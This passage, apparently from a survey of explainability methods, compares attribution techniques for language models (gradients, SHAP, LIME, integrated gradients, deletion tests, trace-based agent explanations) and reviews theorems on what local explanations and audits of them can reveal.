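SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It takes every subset T of the other words, measures how much the output changes when word i joins them, and averages the changes:

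scoreᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [f(T with i) − f(T)]

The factorials make this the average over every order in which the words could join the prompt one by one.

The costs differ enormously:

| Method | Passes through the model for one output | For a prompt of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 and 1 |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward (with the sharing rule) | 1 and 1 |
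| Integrated gradients | S forward, S backward | 20 and 20, if S is 20 |
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 forward | 21 |
| LIME | One forward per altered prompt | Often thousands |
| Exact SHAP | 2ᵈ forward | 1,048,576 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. On long prompts, practical versions of SHAP sample the subsets instead of computing exact values. The counts for the query-only methods assume that the auditor can see the probability of a given output. If the model returns only text, each query requires generating a new reply, which takes one forward pass per token.

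### An alarm with two triggers

The methods can disagree even on a tiny model. Suppose an alarm checks for two words and outputs min(a + b, 1), where a and b are each 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent, so either word sets it off. The input contains both words, and the reference input contains neither.

| Method | Calculation | Score of each word |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | a + b is 2, well above the cap, so small changes do nothing | 0 |
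| Gradient times input | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | min(2, 1) − min(1, 1) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second | 0.5 |
| SHAP | A word adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four versions weighted equally | Best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation | Depends on how the network computes the minimum | 0.5 or 0 |

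LIME's score depends on how much weight each version of the prompt gets. If the version with both words missing gets a tenth as much weight as each of the other three, the score falls from 0.5 to about 0.15, and if it gets no weight, the score is 0.

Relevance propagation can give different explanations for two networks that always produce the same output, because it depends on how each network computes that output. Suppose a and b are inputs that mark whether two words are present. If one unit adds a and b and caps the sum at 1, relevance propagation splits the output equally between them when both words are present, so each word gets 0.5. Another network could compute the same function as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). When both words are present, its inner unit is off, so the constant 1 gets all the credit and the words get none.

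All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient is 0 because a slight change to either word would not change the output. Leave-one-out gives 0 because the alarm would still sound if only one of the words were removed. Integrated gradients and SHAP divide the whole difference between alarm and silence among the words, and since the two words are interchangeable, each gets half.

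Mistaking one kind of score for another can lead to wrong conclusions. A mortgage prompt that states both a ZIP code and the name of the neighbourhood could work like this alarm. Deleting either one alone would leave the denial in place, so both would score zero, and an auditor who concluded that location was irrelevant would be wrong. She would have to delete both to see the effect of location. The scores of 0.5 prevent this mistake, but they describe only one prompt, and mathematicians have proved strict limits on what SHAP and integrated gradients can reveal about a model's behaviour on other prompts.

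### Grading the scores by deletion

Researchers usually grade attribution scores with further deletions. In a comprehensiveness test, they remove the highest-scoring words, and the output should change a lot. In a sufficiency test, they keep only those words, and the output should stay about the same. These tests also measure different things. In the alarm example, either of the two words is enough to produce the output, so an explanation that highlights only one of them passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test.

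A more serious objection is that a prompt with holes in it is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the output changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may simply be handling garbled text badly. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tried to separate the two by comparing each explanation with 50 random selections of the same number of words. They measured how much of the prediction survives when only the selected words remain:

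retention = (f(selected words) − f(empty prompt)) / (f(full prompt) − f(empty prompt))

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 78% probability of being a positive review. The probability is 72% with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% with no text. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the original 0.28 increase over no text, a retention of 0.79. If that beats 46 of the 50 random selections, the explanation has a win rate of 92%. Uninformative scores would win about half the time. The random selections delete the same number of words, so the comparison removes at least some of the effect of garbling the text.

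Basu and Chakraborty also tried both cutting the unselected words and replacing them with text from other examples. Replacing them keeps the prompt at a natural length but can introduce new evidence. For example, a positive review might now contain the words "slow" and "familiar".

They tested seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, selecting the top 20% of tokens either by gradient or by attention, which is how heavily the model's attention layers draw on each token. The largest difference was for Llama-3.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where attention had a win rate of 86.4% when they cut words and 42.6% when they filled the gaps. The gradient's win rate was about 83% both ways. An auditor comparing the two methods would have judged them nearly equal after the first test and the gradient far better after the second.

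Differences this large are unusual. Over the 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median difference for attention was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, filling the gaps left by deleted words usually gave the higher win rate (91.8% against 71.3% for Llama-3.2), probably because cutting four-fifths of the words from a long review damages it badly.

When Basu and Chakraborty cut words, the explanations did worse than random selections in 18 of the 56 English combinations. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which sometimes gave the top scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations anti-faithful and warn that they mislead users. That seems too strong for most of the 18, which were mostly uninformative, since only two had a win rate below 40% and several were within a point or two of 50%.

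The win rates also did not correlate with how well the selected words matched the words people had marked as important, so plausible highlights were no more likely to be faithful. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both ways of removing words and trusting a result more when the two agree, as they did for Qwen on the sentence task (77.3% and 77.5%). The advice is sensible, but both methods leave unnatural text and could share a fault.

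A deletion test can also remove more text for one method than for another. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this problem in an existing metric that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. In a review of 100 words, a method with an average score of 0.1 would keep about ten words and a method with an average of 0.4 would keep about 40, which naturally preserves more of the output. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80, with the 80 coming from scores drawn at random. These random scores beat every established method in the comparison on the sufficiency version of the test.

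Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 average 0.53. With α = ½ they become 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. The ranking of the words stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected amount of text. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 5% to 95% and averaged the results over five datasets.

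With this correction, every method beat random scores on sufficiency, but none was consistently the best. When the test removed the important words, the paper's new method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average on both models. The differences were small on Mistral-7B, where the attribution methods scored between 0.490 and 0.520 and random scores got 0.499.

The methods mostly beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need the surrounding context to do the task at all, or that the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order. Either way, the evidence is weakest for the most common use of attribution, which is picking out the few words that determined the output. Their metric still blanks out embeddings, so it makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the prompts more natural.

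Both studies show how much a ranking of attribution methods can depend on the test. A better check would use a model whose reasons researchers already know. Pando, a set of models with planted behaviours, tests gradient attribution this way.

### Replies that depend on earlier parts of the reply

Most of these tests use single-word outputs, such as "positive", while chatbots write paragraphs. A common way to explain a longer output is to score the prompt separately for each output token and add up the scores. This misses indirect influence. If a model works through a maths question before answering, a number in the prompt may directly affect only the first line of the working, which then affects the answer.

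Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include these indirect routes. They apply an ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring the earlier generated sentences as well as the prompt. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the scores for each sentence add up to 1. If A is the table of these direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is

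Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, A³ through two, and so on. The sum ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

Suppose an answer depends 80% on a line of working and 20% on the second sentence of the prompt, and the working depends entirely on the first sentence. The first sentence then has a direct score of 0 and a total score of 0.8, while the second sentence has a score of 0.2 on both measures.

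Walker and Ewetz tested the idea on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For mathematics questions padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the total score. Including indirect influence raised this coverage by 40% on average and helped in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains came mainly from the methods that remove or replace sentences. Coverage rose from 0.24 to 0.42 for simple sentence removal on Llama 3B, but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 for integrated gradients on Llama 8B.

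This measure assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need, and used them about equally, which may not be true. The deletion tests don't depend on that assumption, and the new scores did better in all 80 of their main comparisons. But those tests replaced prompt sentences with the token that marks the end of a text, which makes the prompts very unnatural. Setting negative scores to zero also discards information that an auditor may want. If an applicant's high income made a denial less likely, the graph would omit it.

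### Long prompts and closed models

An auditor with black-box access must first turn each reply into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring the similarity between the original reply and the reply to an altered prompt. If deleting a sentence from an article hardly changes the model's summary, that sentence gets a low score.

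Their method, MExGen, also reduces the number of queries by starting with large pieces of text. It scores whole sentences first, splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, and scores all the pieces again. For an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leaving out each word in turn would take 801 replies. Scoring the sentences, and then the words of the top three along with the other 37 sentences, would take about 140. MExGen can compute the scores with leave-one-out, a local version of SHAP, or a version of LIME that uses only five or ten altered prompts per piece of text and removes only a few pieces at a time.

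Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested explanation methods on summarization and question answering by removing up to 20% of the input text, starting with the parts each method scored as most important. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, all three versions of MExGen identified more influential text than PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that scores spans of tokens, did. The leave-one-out version was close behind the two more elaborate ones throughout, so an auditor with a small budget loses little by using it.

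The choice of similarity measure matters more. For one summarisation model, the rankings based on text alone correlated at most 0.58 with the ranking based on the model's own probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using probabilities when they are available. It is therefore worth asking a developer for token probabilities, even when they will not share the weights.

They also asked two models to rank the parts of the prompt themselves. Granite-3.3-8B did poorly, scoring 9.5 on news summaries against MExGen's 18.9. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came closer on one dataset, scoring 13.5 against MExGen's 14.1 and tying with leave-one-out. The comparison favours MExGen because they graded the rankings with the same measure that MExGen used to compute its scores.

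Even a few hundred queries per explanation become expensive when an auditor has thousands of replies to explain. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do most of the computation in advance. They collect replies from the closed model and train a small surrogate to give each pair of prompt and reply a number, called the energy, which is low when the two belong together and high when they are mismatched. They then train a second network to choose a few prompt sentences so that these fit a given sentence of the reply and the remaining prompt sentences fit it badly.

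Training the surrogate takes about 20,000 queries, and explaining a prompt afterwards takes none. The paper's version of LIME used up to 1,000 queries per prompt, so at that maximum the surrogate uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts. The surrogate has to be retrained for each new model and, so far, for each kind of task.

To test the explanations, Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They subtracted how well a sentence survived without the chosen facts from how well it survived with only those facts. A higher gap is better:

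| Way of choosing the facts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, using text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own choice | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

In this test, a sentence survived if the new biography still implied it. The surrogate came close to LIME, but it did much worse when Rezaee and colleagues measured similarity of meaning instead. With that measure, the gap on Llama was 0.301 for LIME, 0.240 for simple word matching, and 0.023 for the surrogate.

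The surrogate also learns mostly from pairs of prompts and replies, not from how the model responds when sentences are missing. Rezaee and colleagues accept that this shows association rather than cause. In one of their examples, GPT-4o-mini explained the phrase "half a dozen" using a box of cookies. The surrogate gave 82% of the credit to the instruction "Explain like I'm five", while GPT-4o-mini, when asked, gave that instruction none and 70% to the question itself. Deleting the instruction and asking the question again would directly test its effect on the reply. For an auditor, the surrogate is most useful for picking out replies from a large collection to test this way.

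### Agents and their logs

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system and reading the results. An agent handling airline bookings may have read dozens of messages and database records by the time it cancels the wrong ticket. Token attribution can score all that text for the step in which the agent cancelled the ticket, but the agent may have made the mistake ten steps earlier, when it noted down the wrong booking.

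Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that explanations of agents should start from the execution trace, the log of what the agent did and what it got back. They had GPT-5 read an agent's traces from 50 airline tasks and flag six kinds of fault, without telling it which runs had succeeded. The clearest sign of failure was losing track of the current situation, for example by relying on an outdated restriction. GPT-5 flagged this in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45.2% against 31.6%), perhaps because agents can recover from them.

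The percentages come from small counts (10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones), although elsewhere the study counts 22 failures and 28 successes. In a second set of tasks, which involved browsing the web, only 2 of 33 runs succeeded, so comparing failures with successes reveals very little.

Chaduvula and colleagues also conclude that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose agents' failures, but their experiment does not test this. They applied SHAP to a simple statistical model that predicted success from GPT-5's six labels, not to the words the agent had read. SHAP showed which labels predicted success in general, but it could hardly have shown which message misled the agent in a particular run. The case for traces rests on the simpler argument that an auditor has to find the step that went wrong before it makes sense to score the words that led to it.

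Traces are also long and hard to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that turns a trace into a structured report of each step, then into a short narrative. On two benchmarks and three types of agent, the reports matched the traces much better than reports from a language model that was simply asked to explain the trace. Human judges also rated the narratives as more faithful and more complete. Faithfulness here means agreement with the log. A log can show that an agent cancelled a ticket after reading a certain message, but not whether it would have cancelled the ticket anyway. An auditor who can run the agent again could test this by editing the message.

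### Training a model to expect missing words

A developer could train a model on prompts with words deleted, so that such prompts are no longer unfamiliar to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this throughout pretraining, whereas earlier work did it only in fine-tuning. The paper holds that a score is faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone makes the change it refers to (agreement) and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way (validity). In the paper's analysis, gradients fail on agreement, because removing a word is not a tiny change, and deletion methods such as SHAP fail on validity.

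Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns to restore tokens that were replaced with a special mask token during training, rather than always predicting the next token. The share of masked tokens varies at random between none and all, so the model is trained on almost any pattern of gaps. The mask comes to stand for "no information here", which neither a blank embedding nor a padding token does in an ordinary model. The mask serves as the reference input when integrated gradients is applied to Steerling-8B.

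Training on masks makes it valid to replace a word with the mask and look at the result. It gives weaker support to integrated gradients, which follows a path from the mask's embedding to the word's. Training covers only the two ends of that path, although Madsen and colleagues write that the model has trained on the states along it. The points in between are blends of the two embeddings, which no training text contains. Leave-one-out with the mask would avoid this problem, but it needs one forward pass per word.

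The evidence on performance is encouraging. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. It also has a layer that routes its predictions through about 33,000 named concepts. In experiments with smaller models, adding this layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. But those experiments compared models with and without the concept layer, so they do not isolate how much performance a developer would lose by switching from ordinary next-token training to training with masks, which is what makes word removal valid.

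The evidence on explanation quality also concerns the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability as their models grew, including how well the model detects concepts and how much of each prediction passes through them. All four improved with scale, but none measures whether a word's score predicts the effect of masking that word. Comparing the scores with the results of actual masking on Steerling-8B would be easy, and it would be the most direct test of the proposal.

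An auditor cannot add this kind of training to someone else's finished model, so the approach depends on developers. The training also would not resolve the disagreement over the alarm. If Steerling-8B had learned the alarm's rule, masking either word alone would still change nothing, and the auditor would have to mask both to find out that they matter.

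## Mathematical results on what local explanations can show

In the alarm example, the scores from SHAP and integrated gradients added up to the whole difference between alarm and silence. Many users see this property as a reason to trust these methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with this property and one other can fail to predict how the output would change if one feature changed a little, which people often use them to do. A feature is any single part of the input, such as an applicant's income or a word of a prompt.

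### Completeness and linearity

An attribution method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the average output on the reference inputs:

Σⱼ scoreⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the reference inputs

For SHAP the reference inputs are usually the training data, and for integrated gradients they are usually a single neutral input.

A model without interactions between features has the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). A method is linear if it scores feature j in such a model as if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Leave-one-out deletion is not complete, because it gave both alarm words a score of 0.

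If a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the score. Suppose the reference input is 0, the real input is 2, and there are two models:

- The straight model is f(x) = x.
- The peaked model rises from 0 at slope 2, reaches the value 3 at x = 1.5, and then falls at slope 2.

Both models output 0 at the reference input and 2 at the real input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 2 in both. But if the feature rises from 2 to 2.1, the straight model's output rises to 2.1 and the peaked model's falls to 1.8. An applicant who increased the feature because its score was positive would help herself under the straight model but harm herself under the peaked one.

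### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's problem as a statistical test. She wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near the input, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. She sees only the scores, and uses some rule to answer "rises" or "falls". Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right across all models with the specified rising behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the falling behaviour. For every complete and linear method, and every rule, they proved that

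specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" achieves 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than these.

The theorem assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about, as 0 does when the question is about inputs near 2. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any specified way near the input and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet the second condition.

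The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and adjusts it elsewhere to produce any desired score. Suppose the output has slope −2 between x = 1.5 and x = 2.5 and equals 2 at x = 2. Completeness makes the score 2 − f(0), and f(0) can still take any value. If the output rises in a straight line from 2 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1.5, the score is 0. If the line starts from −5 instead, the score is 7. A model whose output stays at 2 throughout the neighbourhood can also have a score of 2, if f(0) = 0.

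For models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues add up one-feature functions of this kind. Linearity lets them set each feature's score separately, so they can give two models with opposite behaviour exactly the same scores. If the auditor's rule returns "falls" with probability h for those scores, it is right with probability h on the falling model and 1 − h on the rising one. These two probabilities add up to 1, which gives the theorem.

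So a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature, nor does a high score prove that the model is sensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem limits what the scores can guarantee, but they can still be correct for many models, including the straight one. An auditor who has only the scores can't tell whether the model is straight or peaked.

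### Exceptions to the theorem

At x = 2, the plain gradient is 1 for the straight model and −2 for the peaked one, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. How small the change must be depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient at one point. For the peaked model, the gradient at 2 implies that lowering the feature to 1 would raise the output to 4, but the actual output there is 2.

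Linear models are another exception, because their output is a weighted sum of the features. The effect of changing a feature is therefore the same everywhere, and all the methods in the study recover it. The scores can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that gradients, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose one instrument records a signal plus background noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the noise reading gets a large score although it predicts nothing by itself. For an auditor this score is correct, because the model does use the noise reading.

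The theorem also does not cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, such as LIME. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) require neither property. Their method ranks a language model's internal components by learning which ones must be kept to preserve a chosen behaviour, and they note that Bilodeau and colleagues called for methods that optimise the user's task directly. Each method outside the theorem still needs its own evidence that it is accurate.

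### Worst cases and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against the objection that the peaked model is contrived and that training on real data may rarely produce anything like it.

The first result is a calculation for a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of change for between a quarter and a half of the models. Suppose n = 2 and the reference inputs are 0.8 and −0.8, with equal weight. For a = 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average reference output is 0.64, so the score is −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so increasing the feature would raise the output. The sign is wrong whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is true of 31% of the models.

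The second is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find out whether an increase raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

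This is fairly strong evidence that the failures are common when people use SHAP or integrated gradients to predict the effects of small changes, but weaker evidence about audits of language models. The networks were small, and the test favours methods that look only at the neighbourhood of the input, whereas SHAP compares the input with typical training data. With a prompt, people usually want to know what happens if a word is removed, which is closer to what SHAP measures. In the deletion experiments on language models, attribution scores usually beat random ones, though often only slightly.

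Even if such failures were rare under ordinary training, that would not reassure an auditor who distrusts the developer, because the developer could search for a model whose explanations look harmless.

### From continuous features to words

The theorem is about features that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues write that they could prove it in the same way for discrete features that take more than a few values. A position in a prompt can hold any of many thousands of tokens, but tokens have no natural order, so asking what happens when a token "increases" makes no sense. Embeddings vary continuously, and the theorem applies to integrated gradients computed on them, but its conclusion is then about blends of embeddings that no user could type.

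The proof does not work when each word is either present or absent and the reference input is an empty prompt. The proof relies on models without interactions, and in such a model a word's score is fⱼ(present) − fⱼ(absent), which is exactly the effect of deleting the word.

With interactions, however, the same problem comes back. For a prompt of two words, where 1 means present and 0 means absent, the SHAP score of the first word is

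score₁ = ½ [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] + ½ [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

Only the first bracket is the effect of deleting that word from the actual prompt. The second is the effect of deleting it from a prompt that already lacks the other word, where a sufficiently flexible model could behave in any way. SHAP and integrated gradients both give each word 0.5 for the alarm, min(a + b, 1), and for a model that outputs the average, (a + b)/2. But deleting one word leaves the alarm's output at 1 and halves the averaging model's output.

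*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can also misrank features when the inputs are all true or false. The exact theorem therefore does not transfer to words, but in practice an auditor still cannot use a word's SHAP score to work out the effect of deleting it.

### The cost of asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model until the answer is clear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether increasing a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε. She tries n random values in that range and reports an effect if any output changes. She never raises a false alarm, because an output that does not depend on the feature never changes. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, her chance of detecting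 a real effect is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries find it 92% of the time. (If the effect occurs only at the very edge of the range, the chance per query is half as large.)

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. With ten features, the chance of success per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22,000 queries, close to the paper's estimate of roughly 20,000. With 20 features, it takes about 210 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing queries does much better in the worst case.

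A further difficulty is that an auditor of a language model does not know L. Changing one word can reverse an answer. But she may not need to test every combination of changes. Deleting each word and each pair of words from a 20-word prompt takes 210 queries, which would be enough to expose the alarm.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask a broader question: does an explanation allow any reliable conclusion about the model's outputs on other inputs? They start from the class of models that the auditor considers possible. Knowing the output on one input x₀ narrows this class to

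F_predict = all models in the class with the same output on x₀

and the explanation narrows it further to

F_explain = all models in F_predict for which the explanation is also valid

They then draw a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that some model in F_predict can produce a pattern of outputs on the sample that no model in F_explain can. If the two sets can always produce the same patterns, the auditor has learned nothing about those outputs from the explanation.

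Their results cover two further types of explanation. An anchor is a rule that marks out a box around the input, such as "income between 40,000 and 50,000 and no previous default", together with the share of cases in the box that get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input with a different decision. (It is a single example that the provider hands over, whereas a counterfactual prompt edit is a test that the auditor runs.)

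| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different decision | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
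| The closest input with a different decision | – | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The proofs resemble the one for the peaked model. A model that can change arbitrarily fast can match the explanation in a tiny region around the input and do anything just outside it. An anchor without exceptions avoids this problem because it fixes the decision throughout a box. The closest counterfactual also avoids it, because every input closer than the counterfactual must get the original decision. In practice, programs search for counterfactuals with shortcuts that may not find the closest one.

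SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, although it measures each feature's contribution exactly in such models. The contribution at an income of 50,000 may be correct and still imply nothing about the contribution at 50,001. Günther and colleagues prove that if gradients, SHAP or inexact counterfactuals are uninformative for a class of models when the auditor has one explanation, they remain uninformative with any finite number of explanations.

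This standard is very strict because the auditor must rule out even implausible models with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations would support conclusions that are very probable but not certain, and they restrict their results to tabular data. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging and exploration, but where reliability matters, they suggest that providers add information about how simple or stable the model is. This information would be hard to supply for a large language model, but a provider could at least report how often small edits to a given prompt change the answer.

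### Checking a provider's explanations

The results so far concern honest explanations, but a company that screens job applicants might give false ones. The applicants might try to expose the company by comparing the decisions they received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases the applicants would need.

In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions in that region. Anchors specify both explicitly, while gradients and LIME imply a linear rule that holds nearby. SHAP does not fit the framework because its scores specify neither a region nor a rule. The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region where the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, say 10%, and wants to estimate the share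 of all explanations whose local loss is at least γ. She receives n randomly drawn cases, each with its decision and explanation, and cannot choose the cases or ask about others.

The cost depends mainly on what Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality, written λ: the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. They prove that for any auditing procedure there is a model and a set of explanations on which the procedure gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if

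n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two error margins the auditor allows, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small margins, the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. They also give a procedure that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the margin on the threshold and ε₂ the margin on the final estimate. It uses half of the data to check the explanations in the other half. Both bounds have the same cause: the auditor can test a rule only on cases that fall in its region. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a pool of a million applicants will contain about one.

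Regions become this small quickly as the number of features grows. A box that covers half the range of each of 20 independent, evenly spread features contains about one case in a million, because (1/2)^20 is 1/1,048,576. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an example in which no choice of region helps. The data lie on three thin spheres, one inside another, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other class. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule on a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion.

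The problem is probably worse for LIME on text, because a pool of other people's prompts will contain hardly any copies of a given prompt with a few words missing.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, and that the only solution is a third-party auditor with more access, for example to the full model or its training data. The theorem supports their conclusion about users, but an auditor may need much less than the full model. Checking is hard for users because they have to wait for relevant cases to turn up, and an auditor who can choose her own queries can test the region directly.

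### Explanations that save queries

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who chooses her own queries. The company returns a decision and an explanation for each one, and most of the analysis assumes that it is honest. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that at least one pair of inputs differing only in that feature gets different decisions. Without explanations, she can test random pairs of this kind. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, she needs to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one that does.

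Explanations can reduce this number to one. Suppose the auditor knows that the model is a linear classifier, which approves an applicant if a weighted sum of her features exceeds a threshold. The closest input with the opposite decision, called the counterfactual, differs from the original along the direction of the weights. If the two inputs differ in the neighbourhood feature, its weight is not zero and the model is sensitive to it. If they have the same value for that feature, the model ignores it.

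In the worst case, an honest anchor doesn't reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, because it covers only points whose decisions she could already have inferred. More typical anchors helped considerably in experiments. On the Adult dataset of incomes, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries with anchors to learn a linear model's weights equally well.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. The number of queries can grow in proportion to the size of the tree in the worst case, but the averages over 1,000 runs were far lower. These are the results for trees with a maximum depth of 15:

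| Dataset | Feature tested | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings support the view that worst-case results can be too pessimistic. But they depend on the auditor knowing the type of model, and on explanations that are true by construction, as a path through a decision tree is because it is the model's actual reasoning. No available explanation of a language model is nearly as faithful, so the numbers are best read as estimates of how much good explanations could help.

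If the company might lie, the auditor also has to check the explanations. For an anchor, she can sample n cases inside its region and compare the share that receive the stated decision with the share the company reports. The probability that her estimate is off by Δ or more is at most 2e^(−2Δ²n), so 738 queries are enough to be within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Because she can choose her queries, the number she needs does not depend on the size of the region, but she does need a way to generate realistic cases inside it.

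Yadav and colleagues point out that such checks can take more queries than they save. If a feature affects a share Δ of pairs, the number of queries needed grows as 1/Δ² for verification but only as 1/Δ for random testing. An auditor who suspects the company of lying should therefore ignore its explanations and test the model's decisions directly. Neither approach helps if the company answers every query with a different model from the one it uses on real applicants.

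### Averaging local scores into global ones

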